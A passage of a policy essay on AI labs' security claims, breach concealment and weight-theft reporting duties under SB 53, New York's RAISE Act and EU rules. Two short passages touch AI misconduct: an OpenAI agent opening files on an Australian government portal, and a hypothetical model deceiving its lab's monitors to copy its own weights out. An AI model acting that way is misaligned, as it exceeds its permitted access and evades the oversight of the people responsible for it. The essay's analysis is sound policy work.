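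Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide the matter either. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy would interpret any unintentionally ambiguous wording, and Anthropic promised to clarify it later. Karnofsky said he would push for a revision. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated the definition in almost the same words and still did not specify whose employees it covered.

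Habryka and Karnofsky were both well informed and argued in good faith, but at the end they still disagreed about whether Anthropic was keeping its promise to stop corporate spies. The promise excluded state attackers, so the dispute was not about them. A customer comparing two labs' policies would have much less chance of finding out whether either lab was keeping its promises.

### Acts that are costly and partly visible

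Labs can also show that they care about security by giving something up for it. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and prioritised it over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off the training of new models, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

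The engineers' time was probably the smaller part of the cost. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and spent three months on the effort, their time cost about $19 million, which a lab could profitably spend to win a $150 million premium under false pretences. Pausing features could have cost Anthropic far more, since its competitors were releasing their own.

The effort works as a signal only if its net cost is lower for a lab that is serious about security than for one that only wants to look secure. It probably is lower, because the serious lab values the better defences that result. Suppose the effort costs any lab 150, and the improvement is worth 100 to a serious lab and nothing to the other. Their net costs are then 50 and 150, as in the first row of the earlier table.

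A lab's effort on security makes its claims believable only if an insincere lab couldn't fake that effort. Customers could have noticed that Anthropic released fewer new features that spring, but the slowdown might have had other causes. They know about the 150 engineers, and what those engineers were doing instead of building features, only because Anthropic told them. Still, hundreds of employees would know if the story were false, so inventing it would be riskier than making a false claim about how well a network would resist attack.

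Anthropic's list of results also includes setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. So nearly a year after Anthropic declared that it met ASL-3, some clusters apparently still allowed outgoing traffic unless someone had blocked it. The ASL-3 claim may still have been true, since other controls may have been enough, but the changes show how much room for improvement such a claim can leave.

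A lab can also commit in advance to a sacrifice. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of sufficiently capable models if it couldn't meet the ASL-3 security standard. A pause would have been a serious sacrifice, but a lab gives up little by promising one if it expects to judge its own compliance favourably. It can also withdraw the promise. Stelling and colleagues note that the next version of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, moved away from pausing unilaterally.

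### SolarWinds and the legal risk of a false claim

The law can add to the penalty for lying, and an American case against SolarWinds tested this on the company's published description of its own security. SolarWinds, based in Texas, sold network-management software to thousands of businesses and government agencies. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in the software's updates. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the attack in December 2020.

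In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which told customers that SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which staff described serious weaknesses in both.

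In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's passages on passwords and access were false. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the company's praise in them for its own commitment to security was too general for an investor to rely on.

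The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025 and cannot sue again on the same claims. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid the SEC a penalty. The agency said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Shareholders had separately settled for $26 million.

This history gives labs some reasons for caution. The judge accepted that a web page written for customers could mislead investors, so a lab can't assume that only its securities filings carry this risk. Brown spent two years as a defendant, which may worry the people who write such statements more than a fine on their employer would. The market's reaction was also far harsher than the law's. SolarWinds' shares lost about 35% of their value in the month the attack became public, a fall of more than $2 billion. A loss of about that size was needed to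 deter a liar in the earlier example, although this one reflected the attack itself as well as any doubts about the company's honesty.

The deterrent is weaker for a lie that is likely to stay hidden. The SEC began comparing SolarWinds' website with its internal messages after a major attack became public. If FireEye had missed the malicious code, the Security Statement would probably still have been misleading customers years later. A legal penalty therefore has the same weakness as damage to a company's reputation, because the company can discount both by the small chance of exposure.

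The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims whether or not the company is publicly traded. The FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice, but it doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. A lab that sincerely overrated its security could therefore be liable.

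In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which should let only the people on a call see and hear it, while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom agreed to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking the order that follows.

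Journalists and researchers exposed Zoom's claim by studying the software and the data it sent. They can't study the machines that hold a lab's weights in the same way. The FTC, however, can compel a company to hand over internal documents, so it could investigate a lab's claim without waiting for a theft. It would need some reason to start, such as a complaint from an employee.

California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety policy, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A lab might defend itself by arguing about what its policy's wording means, as in the dispute over the word "insider". In the worked example, where a false claim brings in $150 million a year, a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter a lab even if it were certain to be caught.

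Legal risk also affects how labs write. In the SolarWinds case, the court dismissed claims over the company's general praise of its security but let claims over its precise statements about passwords and access proceed. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish fewer precise statements, which are the ones outsiders might be able to check.

There are other reasons to avoid detail. After his argument with Habryka, Karnofsky thought the policy's level of detail was unlikely to be a good idea, because nobody can be confident in advance which measures will matter most. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had found the lists of required controls in its earlier policies "overly rigid". Both reasons may be sound, but the less specific a promise is, the harder it is to show that a lab has broken it.

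## Breaches that firms know of and do not report

In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff about a breach but did not tell the public or the police, and the news came out more than a year later. The argument's second premise is that thefts often stay unknown. This can happen because a lab misses a theft or because it notices the theft and does not report it.

At any time, a breach is in one of four states:

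| State | Who knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | Only the intruder | None that anyone could name |
| Detected and kept inside | The firm | OpenAI's 2023 breach, until July 2024 |
| Reported to government only | The firm and an authority | Confidential reports by European telecoms companies to their regulators |
| Public | Everyone | The Hugging Face intrusion, from July 16, 2026 |

Customers can't tell the first three states apart. The difference matters for changing the law, because a duty to disclose can only affect breaches that firms have detected. An earlier example assumed that 5% of state thefts become known. Suppose that labs detect 20% of such thefts and that a quarter of those reach the public. If labs published every theft they detected, the public would learn of 20% instead of 5%. A customer who initially saw a 30% chance that a state had stolen a lab's weights, and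 then heard of no theft, would lower that estimate to about 26% instead of 29%. Labs would have to detect more thefts to reassure customers much more than that.

### The decision to disclose

A firm that announces a breach loses some customers' trust, pays lawyers and may face lawsuits. A firm that conceals a breach avoids these losses unless someone exposes it, in which case it usually loses more because people also learn that it hid the breach. Let *D* be the loss from disclosing, *E* the larger loss from being exposed, and *q* the chance of exposure. A firm that considers only its own money discloses when *D* is less than *qE*.

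Suppose that disclosing a breach would cost a lab $100 million, and that concealing it would cost $300 million if it were exposed. Disclosure is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is more than one in three. If the chance is 5%, concealment costs $15 million on average, which is $85 million less than disclosure. At that chance, exposure would have to cost more than $2 billion for disclosure to be cheaper.

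The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know about the breach. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of telling a journalist, a breach known to ten people has about a 5% chance of coming out, and one known to 300 has about a 78% chance. With the figures above, disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment once about 81 people know. A lab that wants to conceal a breach therefore has a reason to tell very few of its staff, even though the others could have learned from it.

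A lab can also tell the government about the breach in confidence. Suppose this costs $5 million, and that if the breach later becomes public, the lab loses only the $100 million it would have lost by announcing it. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance that the breach comes out anyway | Tell the public | Tell the government only | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $6 million | $3 million |
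| 5% | $100 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $55 million | $150 million |

The confidential route is the cheapest whenever the chance is between 2.5% and 95%. It would give the government some reports it wouldn't otherwise get, but it would also replace some public announcements, since without it the lab would go public whenever the chance was above one in three. A government that hears of a theft can warn likely targets and help the lab find the weakness, which reduces the harm to third parties. Customers and investors still wouldn't know about the theft, so they would keep rewarding the lab's claims about its security.

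Managers may also disclose a breach for reasons other than money, because they think it right or want other labs to check for the same weakness. The figures therefore understate how attractive disclosure is, but outsiders can't count on these motives.

### OpenAI's breach in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times revealed the breach in a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the breach told the Times that the hacker had copied details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the theft apparently did not include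 training data, algorithms or customer data.

Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board of directors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the Times report, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

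The two sources said the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also saw no risk to national security, since as far as they knew the hacker was acting privately and not for another country.

The first reason resembles the test in American state laws on data breaches. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studied these laws, which require firms to notify consumers when their personal information is lost or stolen. A hacker who copies only technical discussions may not trigger them, even if the discussions are valuable to a rival or a government.

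The second reason is weaker, because a private hacker can sell what he has stolen to a government. OpenAI also had not asked the FBI, which was better placed than the company to find out whether he had foreign connections. The executives may have been right about him, but nobody outside the company could check at the time.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI and later the author of *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Other employees had similar fears, and some asked how seriously OpenAI took security.

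OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. There are several accounts of why:

- Aschenbrenner said the company had fired him for leaking information and that the decision was politically motivated. In a podcast in June 2024, which SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) quotes, he described the leak as a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail.
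- OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.
- The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists, according to Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*.

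SecurityWeek's writer thought the memo was the more likely cause, but offered no evidence beyond the order of events. The cause matters for other breaches too, because employees who expect to lose their jobs for raising security concerns are less likely to speak up, which lowers the chance that a concealed breach comes out.

Aschenbrenner alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the New York Times published the details on July 4, 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". ITPro quoted an outside lawyer, Ilia Kolochenko, who pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed the details of the incident. The account of what the hacker took still depends on two anonymous people, who presumably knew what the executives told the staff but may not have known more.

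The case fits the simple model of disclosure fairly well. OpenAI told its whole staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting, and the news leaked. If the executives had told only ten people, the public might still not know. A company determined to hide the breach would hardly have told everyone who worked there, so the executives probably thought it too minor to publish and were willing to risk a leak.

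People in the industry also saw less danger in stolen AI at the time. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it. A lab would find it harder to say that about the models of 2026.

The breach shows that a leading lab will keep an intrusion to itself when it considers the intrusion minor and the law doesn't clearly require disclosure. It doesn't show that the lab would conceal a theft of weights, which would be much more serious. Disclosing such a theft would damage the lab more, but concealing it would also be harder to justify morally.

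### Three months on an Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September, so there was one delay in noticing the problem and another in reporting it. The case involved an intrusion by OpenAI's own system, not a theft from OpenAI.

Going by the months alone, OpenAI took between one and three months to learn what its agent had done, and then between a day and two months to tell the government. OpenAI may have spent some of the second delay establishing which files the agent had opened, since a premature report could have been wrong.

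OpenAI knew whom to contact, and the government had a direct interest in its own files. A theft of model weights would mostly endanger people with no connection to the lab, so the lab would have nobody in particular to notify. Unless a law set a deadline, the delay in reporting a theft could easily be longer than in this case.

### What happens to share prices

Economists have tried to measure the first quantity in the disclosure decision, the loss from disclosing. They mostly use event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the market's movement and attribute the difference to the news.

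Studies differ on how much announcing a breach hurts a company. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a study by Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004), which found that companies lost 2.1% of their market value on average within two days of announcing a breach. Campbell and colleagues (2003) found a significant fall only after breaches in which someone had gained access to confidential information. A draft by Romanosky and colleagues summarises that study and two other findings. In one, companies' market value fell by 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect soon faded. In the other, breached firms' sales grew more than those of comparable firms over the following year, although their overall performance was worse.

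Later work hasn't settled the question. Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi, in *How does cyber crime affect firms?*, studied announcements from 1995 to 2015 and found substantial losses. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that returns drop briefly when a company discloses its first hack, but that the company's policies change for up to five years. Other studies found an average effect close to zero, or one that shrank over the years as investors saw breached companies recover.

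These studies include only breaches that became public, and firms may have disclosed the mild ones and hidden the rest. A typical breach may therefore cost a company more than the fraction of a percent that the studies found. If disclosure did cost so little, firms would have little reason to conceal anything.

The figures are also a poor guide to the cost of stolen weights. When a retailer loses customers' card numbers, investors can estimate the cost of replacing cards, writing to customers and settling lawsuits. A lab that loses its weights has none of these costs. It loses part of its lead over competitors and perhaps its government's trust, and investors would have little basis for pricing either. Campbell's result suggests that the theft of confidential information lowers share prices more than other breaches do, but a study that combines many kinds of confidential data can't show what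 happens when a company loses its most valuable asset. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares in 2023, so its managers had no daily share price to protect, and no event study would capture the reaction of its private investors.

### The attacks that firms withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, looked for hidden breaches among 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as withheld if the firm had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. In another 86 cases, the firm said, or did not dispute, that the attack had done no material damage.

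| | Disclosed by the firm | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price after three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity on a ten-point index | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Firm's own estimate of damage, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

Share prices fell relative to the market after both kinds of attack, but only the falls after withheld attacks were large enough to distinguish from chance. The difference in severity is statistically weak and the damage estimates cover few cases, but withheld attacks appear more serious on every measure, so firms seem to disclose minor attacks and hide serious ones.

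Part of the larger fall may be a punishment for hiding the attack, rather than a sign that the attack was worse. On either reading, the model's *E* is larger than its *D*, by a factor of about five after a month. At that ratio, a firm would need a chance of exposure above 20% before disclosure became worthwhile. (The ratio is rough, because the two groups of attacks differ.)

#### Why silence doesn't give firms away

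Firms can hide bad news because investors usually don't know whether there is any. Most silent firms have nothing to report, so investors mark down a silent firm's shares only slightly, even when it is hiding something. If investors knew that managers had bad news, then in theory hiding it wouldn't work. Investors would take silence to mean the worst and mark the shares down accordingly. Managers whose news was less than the worst would then rather disclose it, and so on until nearly everyone disclosed.

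Amir and colleagues estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. In their model, investors lower a silent firm's share price by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack. Managers conceal any attack whose disclosure would lower the price by more than that. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. The average disclosed attack lowered the share price by 0.72% over a month. If losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly from zero upwards, the largest loss that managers will disclose is twice the average, or 1.44%.
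2. The average hidden attack, judging by those that outsiders discovered, lowered the price by 3.56%.
3. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%. Managers therefore disclose once investors already see about a 40% chance that the firm is hiding an attack.

The three-day figures give 45%. Both estimates depend on assuming that losses are evenly spread and that the hidden attacks that came to light are typical of those that didn't. If investors also punished firms for concealment, the true figure would be higher.

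For AI labs, outsiders' suspicion is probably far below this level. In the earlier example, customers saw a 30% chance that a state had stolen a lab's weights. If labs detect 20% of such thefts, the chance that a lab has lost its weights and knows it is 6%. The more likely a lab is to miss a theft, the less reason outsiders have to read its silence as concealment, even when it has detected a theft and is concealing it.

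#### Who finds out

Outsiders discovered the withheld attacks in ways that mostly don't exist for model weights. Customers and card companies revealed a breach of 40 million payment cards at the retailer Target, which confirmed it three weeks after it happened. Hackers posted 6.5 million stolen LinkedIn passwords online to get help cracking them. If outsiders are less likely to discover thefts of weights, the study's logic implies that labs would conceal more than ordinary companies do.

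Two of its other findings are more encouraging. Firms that disclosed breaches had more financial analysts following them, an average of 14, compared with 10 for firms that withheld. High-technology companies made up 22% of the disclosing group but 9% of the withholding group, perhaps because they face more lawsuits or find and fix attacks faster. Leading AI labs are technology companies that attract enormous attention, so they may disclose more readily than the average firm. But attention helps less when a lab's records are secret and outsiders can't see the breach.

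A follow-up by Amir and colleagues found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required them to report it. When reporting was more at their discretion, they tended to trade on the information they were withholding. So some managers had a personal reason to delay, which the comparison of the firm's costs leaves out. The result also suggests that a clear trigger for reporting changes behaviour more than an appeal to judgement. This applies well to labs, because lawyers could disagree about whether a theft of weights is "material".

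### What disclosure laws have achieved

California enacted the first American data-breach notification law in 2002, and every other state has since passed one. The laws could help because people who learn that someone has their data can cancel cards or block new credit in their name, and because firms may invest more in security to avoid having to send breach notices.

Romanosky and colleagues tested whether the laws reduced identity theft. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet. They also allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. (The draft had put it at 5.7%.)

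Counting breaches would mislead, according to the draft, though it would have been simpler. Once a law forces firms to disclose breaches, more of them enter the statistics, so the number of breaches appears to rise even if security has improved. The same would happen with AI labs. A government that introduced a reporting duty and then received three reports of stolen model weights would not know whether theft had become more common.

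The 6.1% is a poor guide to stolen weights, because it combines both effects and the first barely applies to weight theft. A bank customer can cancel a card, but people who might later be harmed by a cyberattack using a stolen model can do little to protect themselves. Governments and power grid operators could use a warning to prepare, but only if it went to them rather than to the lab's customers. Researchers could also measure identity theft by counting victims' complaints, even when nobody knew which breach was responsible. A similar study of weight theft would have no such complaints to count.

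Even for personal data, people disagree about whether the laws work. Kesari (2024) reports that legal scholars are pessimistic about them, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

#### Do firms invest more?

The second effect matters more for labs, and Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured it directly in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*. When someone visits a website, the server normally sends the version number of its software. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had stored these version numbers for years. Murciano-Goroff used them to determine the age of the server software at 213,810 American companies, and showed that firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach.

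He then compared companies based in California with those elsewhere, before and after California's law. According to the paper's summary, the law led Californian firms to run software that was 1.8 to 2.8% newer. The introduction gives 1.7%, or about ten days. The thousand most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. Murciano-Goroff called the overall effect modest.

Many firms outside California had Californian customers and so had to obey the law too, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Web servers are also only one part of a firm's security. Even so, a law that exposed firms to lawsuits and bad publicity seems to have changed this basic habit by days or weeks, whereas moving from SL3 to SL4 would require a lab to rebuild much of how it stores and uses its weights.

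*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* used the same kind of comparison but reached a more favourable conclusion, that firms suffered significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Firms under the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and to repair weaknesses in their controls. Disclosure laws tend to increase the number of recorded breaches, so a fall is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. The effect was larger in firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Labs hold such data too, but the fear of having to notify customers gives them a reason to protect customers' files rather than the model's.

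Firms can also respond to a disclosure law by making sure it doesn't apply to them. Many states exempt encrypted data, which a thief can't read without a key. Miller and Tucker (2011), whose study Murciano-Goroff describes, found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with such laws. This response was useful because encryption protects patients. A lab might avoid a duty to disclose in less useful ways, for example by deciding that an intruder who reached a server with weights on it had not "obtained" them.

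### When a duty to report needs inspections

A legal duty to report breaches changes a firm's decision only if hiding a breach carries a risk. Laube and Böhme modeled laws that require firms to report breaches to an authority, which then warns other firms. In the model, two firms have connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority inspects firms at random and fines those with unreported breaches.

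Reporting costs a firm *D* for certain. If the firm conceals the breach, an inspection finds it with probability *a*, and the firm then pays *D* plus a fine *S*. The firm reports if *a*(*D* + *S*) is at least *D*, so the lowest inspection rate that works is

*a* = *D* / (*D* + *S*).

This is the earlier comparison with inspections in place of leaks, and *D* + *S* in place of *E*. Without inspections, *a* is zero and no fine, however large, makes a firm report. If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the authority has to inspect half of all firms. Laube and Böhme worked this out for Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, and found that the authority would have had to make more than 40,000 inspections.

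The table applies the formula to a lab that would lose $100 million by reporting a theft.

| Fine for concealment | Lowest inspection rate at which the lab reports |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 99% |
| $100 million | 50% |
| $900 million | 10% |

A larger fine reduces the need for inspections, but it also punishes honest firms, because an inspector in the model who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assumed that firms miss 20% of breaches and called this optimistic. If labs miss 80% of state thefts, most of the labs that an inspector caught would not have known about the theft.

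They concluded that mandatory reporting benefits society only if a breach at one firm seriously endangers others, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings. They knew of no evidence that authorities are good at this.

AI labs meet some of these conditions better than German firms did. They use the same few cloud companies and some of the same contractors, so a method that works against one lab may well work against another. An intelligence service that received a report might recognise the attacker. Reporting in confidence would harm a lab less than a public announcement. There are also so few frontier labs that an authority could inspect all of them every year, which would make *a* equal to one.

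Detection is the condition that labs are least likely to meet, and the model's assumption that an inspection finds every breach is too optimistic. An inspector who arrived months after a careful theft by a state might find no trace of it. An inspector looking for concealment could instead search the lab's internal records, if given access, because staff who know about a theft will have written messages and incident reports about it. The same records would help to show whether the lab had hidden the theft or missed it.

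The authority would still have to decide whether to punish a lab that had missed a theft. If it fines only labs that knew, a lab can avoid the fine by not looking very hard. If it also fines labs that did not know, labs have a reason to improve their monitoring, but some will be fined for attacks that no lab could have noticed. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) used a companion model to show that mandatory reporting can lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That wastes an ordinary company's money, but for a lab defending against a state, better detection may be worth some waste, because nobody can report a theft before someone notices it.

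## Reporting duties that reach frontier AI developers

As of late November 2026, a lab that noticed a government had copied its weights would have to tell very few people if nobody came to harm. California's frontier AI law would not require a report, and neither would New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A lab that had signed the European Union's code of practice would have five days to tell the European Commission's AI Office. A company listed in the United States would have to tell its investors only if it judged the theft important to them. The table compares these rules with one that Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

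| Rule | Does a theft that hurts nobody count? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No, only an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours after the lab determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only an anonymised yearly summary |
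| EU AI Act | Probably not | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, on the most natural reading | Five days after the lab becomes aware | The AI Office | No |
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Yes, if material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | Investors | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | 15 days after discovery or reasonable belief | A government agency | No |

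Only the securities rule would produce an announcement that customers could read. Under the other rules, labs report to governments, which may help protect third parties but doesn't change a lab's reputation for security. Ordinary data-breach laws would rarely add anything, because they protect personal information.

### California counts a theft only if someone is hurt

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Accessing, copying or altering a model's weights without authorisation is such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A California State Assembly committee's analysis gives the same definition.

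The law lists three other kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does certain dangerous things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

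Only the last of these requires no harm. A lab would probably have to report a model that deceived the lab's monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, but it would not have to report foreign spies who deceived the monitors and stole the weights.

A theft could become reportable later if someone used the stolen model to cause enough harm. Suppose a lab discovers a theft in March 2027, and in 2029 a cyberattack aided by the stolen model kills a hospital patient. The 15-day reporting period would start in 2029 at the earliest, and only if the lab learned that its model had been involved. If the attack instead did $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, and the attackers had supervised the model closely throughout, the lab might never have to report anything.

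SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this does little to speed up reports of stolen weights. Read literally, the law does not count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so a lab that expected a stolen model to kill people the following week could still lawfully wait to report the theft.

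The condition was added late. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on September 5, notes that recent amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* identifies weight theft as one of these kinds. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to thezvi, or roughly $1 million every 15 minutes.

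The analysis doesn't explain the change, but there is a reasonable case for some limit. Without one, a lab might have to report an engineer who opened a weights file before getting the required approval. Business groups objected that 15 days might be too short for a lab to establish the facts. They also warned that foreign adversaries could target the confidential information that labs send to the Office of Emergency Services. That concern is fair for detailed risk assessments but less so for incident reports, which need only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model.

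SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A lab that knew a government had stolen its weights could stay silent, but it might break the law by assuring the public that the weights were safe. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would usually protect a lab that had not detected the theft.

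An employee who knew of a concealed theft could also report it to the state's Attorney General. The law protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a catastrophic risk or that the company has misled people about one. The late amendments removed this protection for contractors, although several of Anthropic's failures in 2026 involved contractors' access or platforms.

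### New York adopted California's definition

New York's RAISE Act originally took a broader approach. An earlier Senate print of the bill counted the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt. A theft by a hostile state would probably have met this test, although a lab could have disputed how much evidence of danger the theft provided. The lab would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

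Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators restored some stronger measures through negotiation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended text, defines the theft of weights as California does, including the requirement that it result in death or injury. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

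Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder for a lab to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. But New York's faster deadline covers a narrower set of events, and it doesn't apply to a theft outside that set.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two laws. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protection.

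New York may widen its reporting duty without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose additional reporting requirements. The office might try to use this power to require labs to report every theft of model weights, though a lab could object that the legislature deliberately left out harmless thefts.

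### Stolen weights under European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and protect those models against cyberattacks. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Secretly copying a model file would cause none of these immediately, unless a court treated the loss of a trade secret as serious harm to property.

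The EU's code of practice is more specific. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that a developer may show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a different deadline for each kind of incident:

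| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code therefore treats reporting a theft of weights as more urgent than reporting a death. Exfiltration includes an "unauthorised actor" accessing weights or transferring them out of secure storage, whether or not anyone is injured. The lab must report even if it only suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood". Its first report covers details such as the dates, the chain of events and the lab's response. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

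The wording leaves a reluctant lab with two arguments for staying silent. First, the deadlines apply when the "involvement" of a lab's model has led to a breach, and a lab could argue that its model hadn't led to anything because human hackers had copied it. This argument is weak, because the code's definition would hardly include unauthorised actors if thefts by outsiders didn't count.

The better argument for a lab is that a theft isn't a "serious" incident until it has caused one of the harms in the AI Act. The code covers only serious incidents, and the Act's definition prevails for any term the Act defines. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* observes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Even so, a lab that relied on this argument would have to explain to the AI Office why it had ignored a deadline that explicitly mentions model weights.

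When a state steals a model, an American lab's duty to report the theft could also conflict with American secrecy law. Suppose a US intelligence agency learns of the theft by spying on the thief and warns the lab in confidence. The lab is now aware of the breach and has five days to report it to the EU's AI Office. The code lets a lab redact its report to comply with other EU law, but it doesn't mention American secrecy law. The lab would presumably invoke the provision that allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances".

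### Anthropic's proposed definition

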